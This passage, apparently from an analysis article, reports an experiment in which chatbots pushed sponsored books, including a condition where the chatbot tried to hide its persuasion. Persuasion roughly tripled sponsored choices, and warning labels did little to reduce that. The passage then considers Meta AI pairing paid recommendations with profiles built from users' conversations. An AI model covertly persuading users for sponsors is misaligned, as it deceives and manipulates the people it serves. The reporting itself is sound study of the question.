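| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
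| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot tried to persuade participants, they chose sponsored books at nearly three times the rate of those using the search page. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Afterward, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade.

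The 61.2% figure is weak evidence about a boot ad on Instagram, because the effect came from what the chatbot said in favor of the books. Listing sponsored books first in the chat did not by itself produce a significant increase over the search page. The experiment also did not test targeting, since the researchers chose the sponsored books at random rather than from what readers had said.

The results would matter much more if Meta let advertisers pay for recommendations in Meta AI's answers. Meta could then combine the persuasion that Salvi and colleagues measured with a profile like the one Tang and colleagues built, but based on months of conversations instead of half an hour.
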